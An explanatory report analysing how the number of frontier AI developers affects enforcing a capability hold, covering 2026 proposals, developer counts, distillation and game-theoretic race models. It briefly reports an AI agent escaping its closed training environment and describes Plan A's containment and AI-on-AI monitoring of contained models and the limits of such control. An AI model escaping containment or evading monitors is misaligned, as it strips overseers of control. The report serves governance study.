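# Why the number of frontier AI developers affects whether a capability hold can be enforced

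## What a capability hold is and what enforcing one requires

A capability hold is an arrangement that keeps the most advanced AI at or below a stated level of capability for a time, so that safety research and public institutions can catch up. It binds frontier developers, which are organisations, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that could train a model above the held level while the hold is in force. A developer breaches the hold by building a model above that level, even if it doesn't release the model. In 2026 several leading companies published proposals that come close to a hold. A common objection is that there are too many developers for anyone to enforce a hold.

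A hold differs from a permanent ban in that the parties expect to lift it, either on a set date or once they can show that the next level is safe. That expectation makes enforcement harder in one respect, because a developer that plans to resume will keep its chips, staff and best ideas ready, and these would also speed up a breach.

A slowdown limits how fast capability rises without capping it. Much of what the industry calls "pacing" is a slowdown, though advocates also use the word for stopping. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing does not mean halting model training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also delayed training its next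 model by at least six weeks, Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compared the 14-day offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe course is to stop.

The distinction between a hold and a slowdown blurs when a hold comes in steps. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued in a March 2026 essay for restraint at each new capability level, with standards that developers must meet before moving to the next. Each step is a hold, and together the steps amount to a slowdown.

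### Why hold AI at a useful level

The case for a hold depends on there being a range of capability in which AI is strong enough to help with alignment research (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) but too weak to cause a catastrophe if that research has gone badly so far. Time in that range is worth more than time before it, which is why Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act in the world, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, and Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

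Carlsmith argues that the amount of time available for research still matters even if AI researchers working at machine speed do nearly all of the work. Carlsmith also grants that the argument depends on some optimism about present methods. Someone who thinks alignment research on today's kind of AI is hopeless has no reason to spend the time on it, and should prefer to give up advanced AI altogether or look for ways to make human researchers more capable.

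A hold also delays whatever good a safe and more powerful AI would do. Carlsmith puts rough numbers on this. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Suppose that safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would end both. To be worthwhile, another year of delay would then have to cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or present lives. That seems easy to achieve early in a hold but may not be after decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people now alive, supports a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith gives weight to future generations and would accept a longer one. The length matters for enforcement because a ten-year hold gives many more organisations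 time to reach the frontier than a one-year hold.

### The proposals of 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both discussed pausing if others did the same. The same condition appeared in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a hold possible, but they did not ask for a hold itself.

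The most detailed plan for a hold, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in the same month. The forecasting group offers this year-by-year scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander (2026) describes the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace the existing chips, and the group estimates that they could find 98.5%. All of these chips go into licensed data centres that each side's auditors may inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop.

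Companies keep training and selling models inside those data centres, under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops at about the level of the best human experts. Alexander speaks of roughly ten years at that level, although the scenario itself moves on sooner. During the hold, many of these AIs work on alignment. The data centres are built to contain them, so nobody has to assume they are trustworthy. Outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the contained AIs do. The authors do not expect such measures to contain a superintelligence, so the ceiling stops at expert level.

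Plan A involves many companies, but only two governments have to reach the agreement. Other countries join later as something like observers, and Alexander regards their consent as a courtesy, since none of them could do much with AI alone.

In November the companies began to discuss levels. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers would adopt common limits and not pass each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, built on this proposal. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence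 may become relative to people, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. This is close to a hold because it fixes a level as well as a speed. But it does not propose a first limit, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, and it does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

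Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on pretraining alone. Models also learn in a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good answers, and perplexity does not measure the resulting gains. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. A limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning.

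### The claim about numbers

Doubts about coordination predate all of these proposals. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues that people who worry about dangerous AI are too quick to dismiss slowing it down because that "would involve coordinating numerous people". A more precise version of the doubt, now common, is that a hold is feasible with two developers, difficult with five and hopeless with twenty.

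There is a serious argument that a capability hold is easier to enforce among fewer developers. Two developers can watch each other closely. If something goes wrong, each knows who did it, and each knows that its own breach would end the arrangement. With twenty, there are more places to inspect and more suspects, and any one developer may hope its breach will go unnoticed. One breach may also be enough to undo the restraint of all the others, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one thinks the danger is exaggerated. Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to restraint, lists the large number of actors able to build AI unsafely among the reasons a hold of several decades would be hard to sustain. The same list includes the possibility that a new government pulls out and the difficulty of policing research on algorithms, which would also make a hold between two developers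 harder to sustain.

In this report, the number of developers means the number of independent developers. A developer is independent if no other developer controls its decision to keep or break the hold, so two laboratories under one owner count as one. Dividing enforcement into five requirements helps show how the number of developers affects it.

A capability hold has to cover everyone who could train dangerous AI. Plan A does this by controlling chips. It assumes that each government will hide as many chips as it can, about 1.5% of its stock, and calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The calculation fails if someone finds a way to train dangerous AI on modest hardware. Alexander accepts that once a university-sized computer is enough, anyone could be hiding one, and an agreement that does not rely on trust becomes impossible.

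Keeping the hold also has to be worth more to each developer than breaking it. In September OpenAI paused work on its strongest models because an AI agent had escaped its closed environment during training. Constantin reported that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The temptation to break a hold can grow while it lasts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that companies under a perplexity limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that then broke the limit could apply them all at once and reach nearly the capability it would have had without the limit.

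Others must be able to detect a breach. Verification means checking, through inspection, records or technical means, that a developer is keeping the hold, and it needs a measure that developers cannot easily game. Perplexity can be gamed. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Subtler tricks would be harder to spot, so auditors would have to read the training code and data and try to draw out abilities that a company had concealed. Even when reported honestly, a given perplexity may not correspond to a fixed level of capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov found that among models whose developers publish the trained parameters, capability scores at constant perplexity still rose about half as fast as the group's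 best scores. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a limit on perplexity alone would slow capability gains to about half speed instead of stopping them.

Enforcing a capability hold depends as much on access to developers as on how capability is measured. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to host some. They should shorten the detection lag, the time between a breach and others learning of it.

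Enforcing a hold also requires trust, because developers act on what they believe about each other, and they can wrongly believe either that another developer is complying or that it is cheating. If a developer is wrongly found to have broken the hold, the arrangement could end even though nobody had broken it. Plan A is meant to work without trust by making the deal worthwhile even for a side that expects the other to cheat as much as it can. But each government must still believe that the monitoring equipment works and that nobody has tampered with it. The choice of inspector also affects trust. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September essay, but Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself.

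Finally, someone must be able to respond, and detection and response together must take less time than a breaker needs to gain a lead that nobody can reverse. Plan A can work with slow responses to hidden chips only because 1.5% of chips would take so long to yield anything. A large company that openly broke a hold with all of its chips would leave far less time. Carlsmith considers responses ranging from an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy, through export controls, to data centres that the parties deliberately build so that others could attack them if cooperation broke down. Direct attacks risk war between great powers. Companies have much weaker tools against each other than states do, and competition law may limit even their freedom to make agreements.

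The number of developers affects each of these requirements, but at different rates. The spending of a central inspector, which checks every developer and reports to all of them, rises in proportion if it spends the same amount on each, from 2 units with two developers to 5 with five and 20 with twenty. The number of checking arrangements rises faster if every pair of developers needs its own, from 1 with two developers to 10 with five and 190 with twenty. The market share a developer could gain by breaking the hold rises towards a ceiling of 100%. If all developers have equal shares and the one that breaks the hold could take the whole market, it would gain 50% of the market with two developers, 80% with five and 95% with twenty.

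When the work of enforcing a hold rises in proportion to the number of developers, each developer's share stays the same, so a hold that two can sustain is also sustainable for twenty. With checking in pairs, each developer's share grows from half an arrangement to nine and a half, so at some number the hold takes more work than it is worth. If a difficulty has a ceiling, most of its effect comes with the first few developers. It may already defeat the hold at five, but if it doesn't, fifteen more developers add little. The claim that a hold is difficult with five developers but hopeless with twenty therefore depends on at least one requirement that keeps getting steeply harder to meet after five, and that nobody can reorganise to slow the increase, as a central inspector does for checking in pairs.

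## Which developers a hold must cover, and how that number changes

A hold must cover every developer that could otherwise get past the held level before the hold ends. Counting them requires estimating how many months each developer needs to do so, and the count depends on both the level and the length of the hold. If governments froze AI today at the level of the best current models, a three-month hold would need to bind only the few companies already there, while a two-year hold would also need to bind companies that are now a year behind.

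A hold set at a lower capability level must cover more developers from the first day. If it were set at the level the best models had reached eight months ago, the leading Chinese companies would already have reached it. A higher level, such as the expert level at which Plan A stops, leaves time to prepare, but nobody can say today which companies will be close to it when the hold begins.

### The count in late 2026

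In November, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, described the frontier as largely a contest among three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul also names four other American companies that build their own models (xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia), without saying how far behind they are. The article lists 15 Chinese companies as well, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei. The total is 22 companies, but the Chinese list is only a selection.

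The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score that accounts for how hard each test is. By that score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in April that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

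Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, seemed to change this. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the race as even. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), showed how much the estimated gap depends on the measure. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind the US frontier on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's score.

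Because a hold is meant to limit dangerous abilities, a gap in those abilities matters more than a gap in web design. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to break into a browser's software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The two institutes did not estimate how many months this gap represents.

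Chinese companies publish the trained parameters, or weights, of many of their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best such models three months behind the leaders in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. In hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for other open-weight models it had tested. These figures show no clear trend, but they mean that a company with no model of its own can start about half a year behind the leaders by downloading one.

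The leading group can also change quickly. In July, scaling01 found Google's models trailing the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index. Four months later, Gul counted Google among the three leaders.

### Companies, governments or owners of computing power

Counting governments instead of companies gives two parties for a hold to cover. According to *Introducing Plan A*, every company able to design or make advanced AI chips is in the United States, China or a country that depends closely on one of them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says the American government could already order its companies to slow down with almost no preparation. But this power reduces the number of independent developers only when a government uses it. Until then each company decides for itself, and Gul describes Chinese companies as competing as fiercely with each other as with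 foreign rivals.

Counting only the two governments also leaves out a lot of enforcement work. By Gul's list, Washington would have to make seven companies comply, and Beijing at least 15.

About five developers have enough computing power to train a frontier model. No one has published a census, but the size of planned models offers a rough guide. In July scaling01 reported that OpenAI, Meta and xAI's parent company SpaceX were working on models with around ten trillion parameters, and that Anthropic's Mythos was rumoured to be about that size. Adding Google makes five. Most Chinese developers have far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anthropic describes democratic countries' lead in computing power as substantial, though it also argues for policies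 that would preserve that lead and has a commercial interest in them.

However, developers can use chips they don't own. Moonshot rents computing power abroad. Without it, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A hold that bound only data centre owners would have to make them responsible for what their customers train.

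Counting companies gives about 20, or 22 on Gul's list, but many of these could not train a leading model this year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found a narrower group of 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of frontier models. That count leaves out any company close to the frontier that has published no plan.

People who agree on the facts can still put the number at two, five or 20, depending on the scenario they have in mind. Two is right if both governments have taken charge and no third country has enough chips to matter. About five is right for a short hold that companies agree among themselves. If no government steps in and the hold lasts for years, the number is closer to 20 and may be higher.

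### How followers reach the held level

A follower can catch up through its own research, using the chips, staff and data it has at home. *America First* points out that Chinese companies invented several techniques that American ones now rely on. Gul reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. A hold among American companies would not stop this work. Followers also save effort because the leaders have already shown which research directions work.

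Distillation is faster. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that the methods are becoming more sophisticated, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation. According to analysts cited in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026), distillation only partly explains the narrowing gap, and more efficient use of limited hardware also contributes.

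Distillation raises a model towards the level of its teacher but helps much less beyond that. During a hold, the best teacher on the market would be at the held level. A company that depended heavily on distillation could therefore come close to that level and still be unable to exceed it.

Leaders' methods also spread through publications, departing staff and theft. A thief could copy an unreleased model, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. During a hold, theft is more dangerous than distillation because it can take a follower past the held level. Companies may discover training methods that they leave unused during the hold, and someone who stole those methods would have no reason not to use them.

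Finally, training a model to a fixed level of capability takes fewer chips over time, because chips and algorithms both improve. If the computing power needed halves every year, a developer with a tenth of today's requirement would have enough in 3.3 years, and one with a hundredth in 6.6. If it instead fell to a third each year, these times would shrink to 2.1 and 4.2 years. The true rate is uncertain. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less, but training a model takes far more computing power than running one.

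### What happens to followers when the leaders stop

Most published gaps measure how long ago the leaders had the ability that a follower has now. As scaling01 points out, one can also estimate how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level, which is a longer time. From the trend in Epoch AI's score, scaling01 projected that at the end of December, Moonshot and Z.ai would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The delay would be 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai, with a plausible range of about 6.6 to 12.5.

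Even this projection assumes that American companies keep releasing better models for others to learn from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that what matters for a hold is how big the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the abilities that Chinese companies develop at home from those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training material. They focus especially on distillation because it probably matters a lot and American companies can do something about it.

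The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. At its present pace, China would close that gap in about four to eight months. Taking 12 months would mean moving at between a third and two-thirds of that pace. The estimates therefore imply that the rest of China's present pace, also between a third and two-thirds, depends on American companies continuing to advance.

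This is the basis for the claim that a hold in one country would also slow its rivals. Under an American hold, rivals would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. American companies would also have time to improve their security, which would make any later breakthrough harder to steal. *America First* predicts the same effect on open-weight models from the rest of the world.

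OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation this year, which provides a partial test of the argument because such defences, like a hold, take away good teacher models. The Business Times reported that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of those defences. The report supports the argument, but it relies on one anonymous source and concerns only one model. Since 19 November, American rules have also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, so any later delay will have at least two possible causes.

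Followers have also found a way around the defences. After the two companies clamped down on distillation, Chinese developers turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. More leaders make distillation harder to prevent, because a follower needs only one good model to distil from. If each of three leaders has an 80% chance of keeping distillers out, and their chances are independent, all three succeed about half the time. With five leaders, all five succeed about a third of the time.

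A hold usually leaves existing models on sale, and the simplest version that the AI Futures Project proposes would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Chinese companies could keep learning from those models until they had nearly caught up. The hold would therefore slow a company a year behind much less than one about to pass the held level. Developers would bunch together just below the limit, and a hold that began with three clear leaders could end with a dozen companies at almost the same level.

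For these reasons the AI Futures Project treats a purely American hold as temporary. It could last about a year, during which China might choose to follow or the two governments might reach an agreement. If neither happened and China was about to take the lead, American companies could speed up again.

### Hidden projects

A longer hold depends on controlling chips, which inspectors must first find. They could locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, because most AI chips sit in data centres the size of small cities that each draw as much electricity as a power plant can supply. Investigators could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Auditors at the factories would then follow every new chip to a licensed site.

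The missing 1.5% is about one chip in 67, and how many hidden developers it could support depends on who holds it. A government that had gathered all of its missing chips could run one serious project. If 15 companies had each hidden an equal share, each would have 0.1% of the country's chips, too few for most purposes. Adding developers does not by itself add hidden computing power, but it gives investigators more records to check and more chances to miss something.

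Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage over rivals with about 65 times as much computing power. But the project could breach the hold many years sooner by building a single forbidden model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training run that passes the held level takes 10% of a country's chips for three months. A hidden project with 1.5% of the chips could complete the same run in 20 months. If better methods halve the computing power required each year, a run that begins two years into the hold would take only five months.

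Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the hold. If the aim is to stop either country from dominating the other, a single hidden model changes little. But 1.5% is too much if one model above the limit could escape and cause a catastrophe by itself.

### How a hold that starts with three could come to need 20

The table below shows how a hold would play out if it began now, at the level of today's best models, and bound only the three leading developers. It assumes no controls on chips, distillation or publication. The first year is based on the estimates above, and the later rows are much less certain.

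| Time since the start | Developers able to pass the held level | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
| During the first year | about 5 | xAI and Meta, which are building models of similar size |
| During the second year | about 9 | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, after about a year of catching up |
| Third to fifth year | about 20 | Most other companies on Gul's list, as training gets cheaper |
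| Later | more than 20 | Companies that build no models today and, eventually, large universities |

New companies can appear faster than this. Xiaomi, best known for phones, released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within a year the series received nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan entered in June 2026 and reached the marketplace's top three that month. Traffic depends on price as well as ability, so neither company was necessarily close to the frontier. But neither would have been on a list of developers drawn up two years ago.

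Controlling chips would do the most to stop the number of developers from growing, because every row after the first requires someone new to get enough computing power. The November restrictions on foreign data centres are a limited version of this. Companies could also stop publishing weights and methods near the held level, and all the leaders would have to block distillation equally well. If both governments enforced the hold, the agreement would have only two parties, however many companies caught up, until a third country acquired enough chips. Mergers could also reduce the number of developers, but they would not stop new companies from entering.

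The governments could also raise the held level in steps. If it rose as fast as followers could advance by their own research, no new company would reach it. But each step would let the leaders sell better models, which followers could distil to advance faster. Raising the level therefore keeps down the number of developers the hold must cover only if the leaders can stop followers from copying their models.

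## How the number of competitors changes the pressure to race

A developer that keeps a hold gives up whatever it could have gained by racing, that is, developing as fast as possible regardless of the risk. Several researchers have modelled what developers do when nothing restrains them. Their models show how much pressure each developer would be under to break a hold and how that pressure changes when more rivals join, but they can't show whether a hold would last.

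The models work in roughly the same way. Each developer chooses how much risk to take based on what it expects the others to choose. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. All the developers may still be worse off in an equilibrium than if they had all chosen differently.

### Cutting precautions to finish first

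*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later work on AI races still builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and m, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk because the losers never finish building their AI.

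A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number m measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. At m = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the gap in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams. At m = 6, it gains only a sixth of that gap, so dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

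Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then face the same choice, so in equilibrium they pick the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, consider what happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, d.

If teams' capabilities are spread evenly over a range m, a team that cuts safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/m, however many rivals it has. More rivals make any one team less likely to come first, but they also put more teams near the top score, so a small gain is more likely to decide the race. These two effects cancel. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s in either case and the team gains e if the success is its own. The total benefit of cutting safety is therefore d × s × e/m.

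Taking fewer precautions hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. In that case, the probability that its AI causes a disaster rises by d, so the expected loss is d/n. In equilibrium the benefit equals this loss, which gives a precaution level of s = m/(en). If m is below en, the risk of disaster is 1 − m/(en). If m is at least en, every team takes full precautions and there is no risk.

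Adding teams raises the risk because it gives each team less reason to be careful. A team with 19 rivals will probably lose, so it seldom faces the consequences of its own weak precautions. If m and e are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 95% with twenty. No team gains from this, because all of them cut their precautions equally and each has the same chance of winning as if all had taken full precautions.

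Enmity matters as much as the number of teams because the formula uses only the product of the two. Twenty teams with an enmity of 0.1 face the same 50% risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to the pressure to race unless one also knows how much they mind losing to each other.

### When teams know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that ignorance about capabilities was close to the real situation, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their released models in public tests, although they know less about each other's unreleased ones. The version of the 2013 model in which every team knows every team's capability therefore fits better today.

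In that version the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must choose a safety level lower than s by the gap in capability between them. Winning would then be worth s minus the gap to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when s is the gap divided by e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

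The average gap between the top two teams shrinks as more teams compete. It is m/(n + 1), which is a third of the range of capabilities with two teams, a sixth with five and a twenty-first with twenty. If m is no greater than e, the average risk is 1 − m/(e(n + 1)). When m and e are both 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams, 83% with five and 95% with twenty.

By the time a hold ends or breaks down, followers may have caught up to just below the limit. In the model, a leader with no lead takes no precautions, even if it has only one rival. A long hold could therefore lead to a more dangerous race than the one it interrupted, unless it had also produced better safety methods or reduced the enmity between developers.

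In this model, knowing more about rivals increases the risk. With two teams and m = e = 1, it rises from 50% to 67% when capabilities become public. This is a problem for a hold, because verification reveals what developers can do. But the model assumes that the slightest lead guarantees victory. A later paper on races between states, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allows for luck and finds that states cut more corners when they learn they are close in capability, but compete less when they learn they are far apart.

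### When more teams lower the risk

More teams bring more danger except when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case, strong teams expect to win and have little reason to take risks. In equilibrium, a team's safety level is its capability divided by en − e + 1, up to a maximum of 1, which means full precautions. The most capable team still wins, so a disaster is possible only if every team's capability is below en − e + 1.

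An extra team raises the threshold, because each team worries more about losing when it has more rivals. It also makes it less likely that all the teams are weak.

With an enmity of 0.5, the capability threshold below which a team takes some risk is 1.5 for two teams and 3 for five. If capabilities range up to 6, two teams both fall below the threshold one time in 16, with an average risk of a third in those cases, so the overall risk is about 2.1%. Five teams all fall below theirs only one time in 32, with an average risk of a sixth, so the overall risk drops to 0.5%. If capabilities range only up to 3, the rising threshold matters more. Two teams both fall below it a quarter of the time, so the overall risk is about 8%. With five teams, the threshold covers the entire range, so the winner practically always takes some risk, and the overall risk is 17%.

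The exception disappears as the number of teams grows. When capabilities range up to 6, risk is lowest with five teams, and by ten teams it is higher than with two. With twenty teams, the threshold is 10.5, which no team can reach, and the risk is 46%. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for all three versions of the model.

| Settings | What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams | Twenty teams |
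|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, e = 1 | No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| m = 1, e = 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| m = 1, e = 1 | Every capability | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| m = 3, e = 0.5 | No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| m = 3, e = 0.5 | Its own capability | 8% | 17% | 73% |
| m = 3, e = 0.5 | Every capability | 16% | 33% | 72% |
| m = 6, e = 0.5 | No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 40% |
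| m = 6, e = 0.5 | Its own capability | 2.1% | 0.5% | 46% |
| m = 6, e = 0.5 | Every capability | 8% | 19% | 52% |

This model gives some support to the popular view that five developers are manageable and twenty are not, provided that developers don't hate losing to each other and can't gain much by cutting corners. In that milder race, most of the damage comes as the number of teams grows from five to twenty. In a fierce race, most of it comes with the first five, so having five developers is already very bad.

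### Splitting the same resources among more developers

In that model, each new team brings its own capability, but in reality a new developer may have to compete with the others for the same chips and researchers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies developers that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Spending on speed improves a developer's chance of building AGI first but leaves less for making it safe.

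When more developers share the same total resources, such as chips, they devote a larger part to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

In the model, a developer can also expect to benefit from somebody achieving AGI as long as the number of developers stays below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but developers race anyway. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race.

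Suppose, using invented numbers, that five equal developers are racing to build AGI. There is a 60% chance that AGI succeeds and brings the winner 100, and a 40% chance of a disaster in which every developer loses 200, whether or not it raced. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so the expected payoff from racing is 12 − 80 = −68. If one developer drops out and the risk stays the same, its expected payoff is −80, so it does better by racing despite the large expected loss. With twenty developers, the advantage of racing shrinks from 12 to 3 but does not disappear. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, in which fear of coming second leads rivals to undervalue the option of waiting.

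Competitive pressure may explain why heads of AI companies warn about their own products and ask for regulation while investing billions. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. If so, a company's support for a hold is some evidence that it would welcome one, but it doesn't show that the company would keep to the hold if others could break it.

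More resources per developer always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of developers. Extra resources lower the risk when there are fewer developers than the critical number, because each can do more safety work, and raise it when there are more. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire among a handful of developers if governments imposed them without also capping capability.

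A new entrant's effect on the race depends on its goals as well as on the increase in the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances, because it offers a safer route to AGI and private developers respond by becoming more careful.

### How much of the pressure comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates and quantifies the reasons for racing. The model covers a period of rapid progress, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides once what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A larger share means finishing earlier, with less time to learn about safety. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them stood to gain.

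Several of the starting figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which three companies going at full speed take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan assumes that full speed means spending half of all computing power on capability research. Gan calculates that for three competing developers to choose that share, a one-year lead must make a developer's odds of winning the commercial prize against any one rival 2.5 times as high.

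Gan measures the pressure by how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it, and calls this amount the hurdle. It is a percentage of cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. When risk is low, 1% of hazard is about one percentage point of probability. If a common rule set the same research share for everyone, the developers as a group would accept a month of delay for a reduction of 0.25%, just enough to make up for waiting for their profits. A developer racing against two others would demand 8.3%, or 33 times as much.

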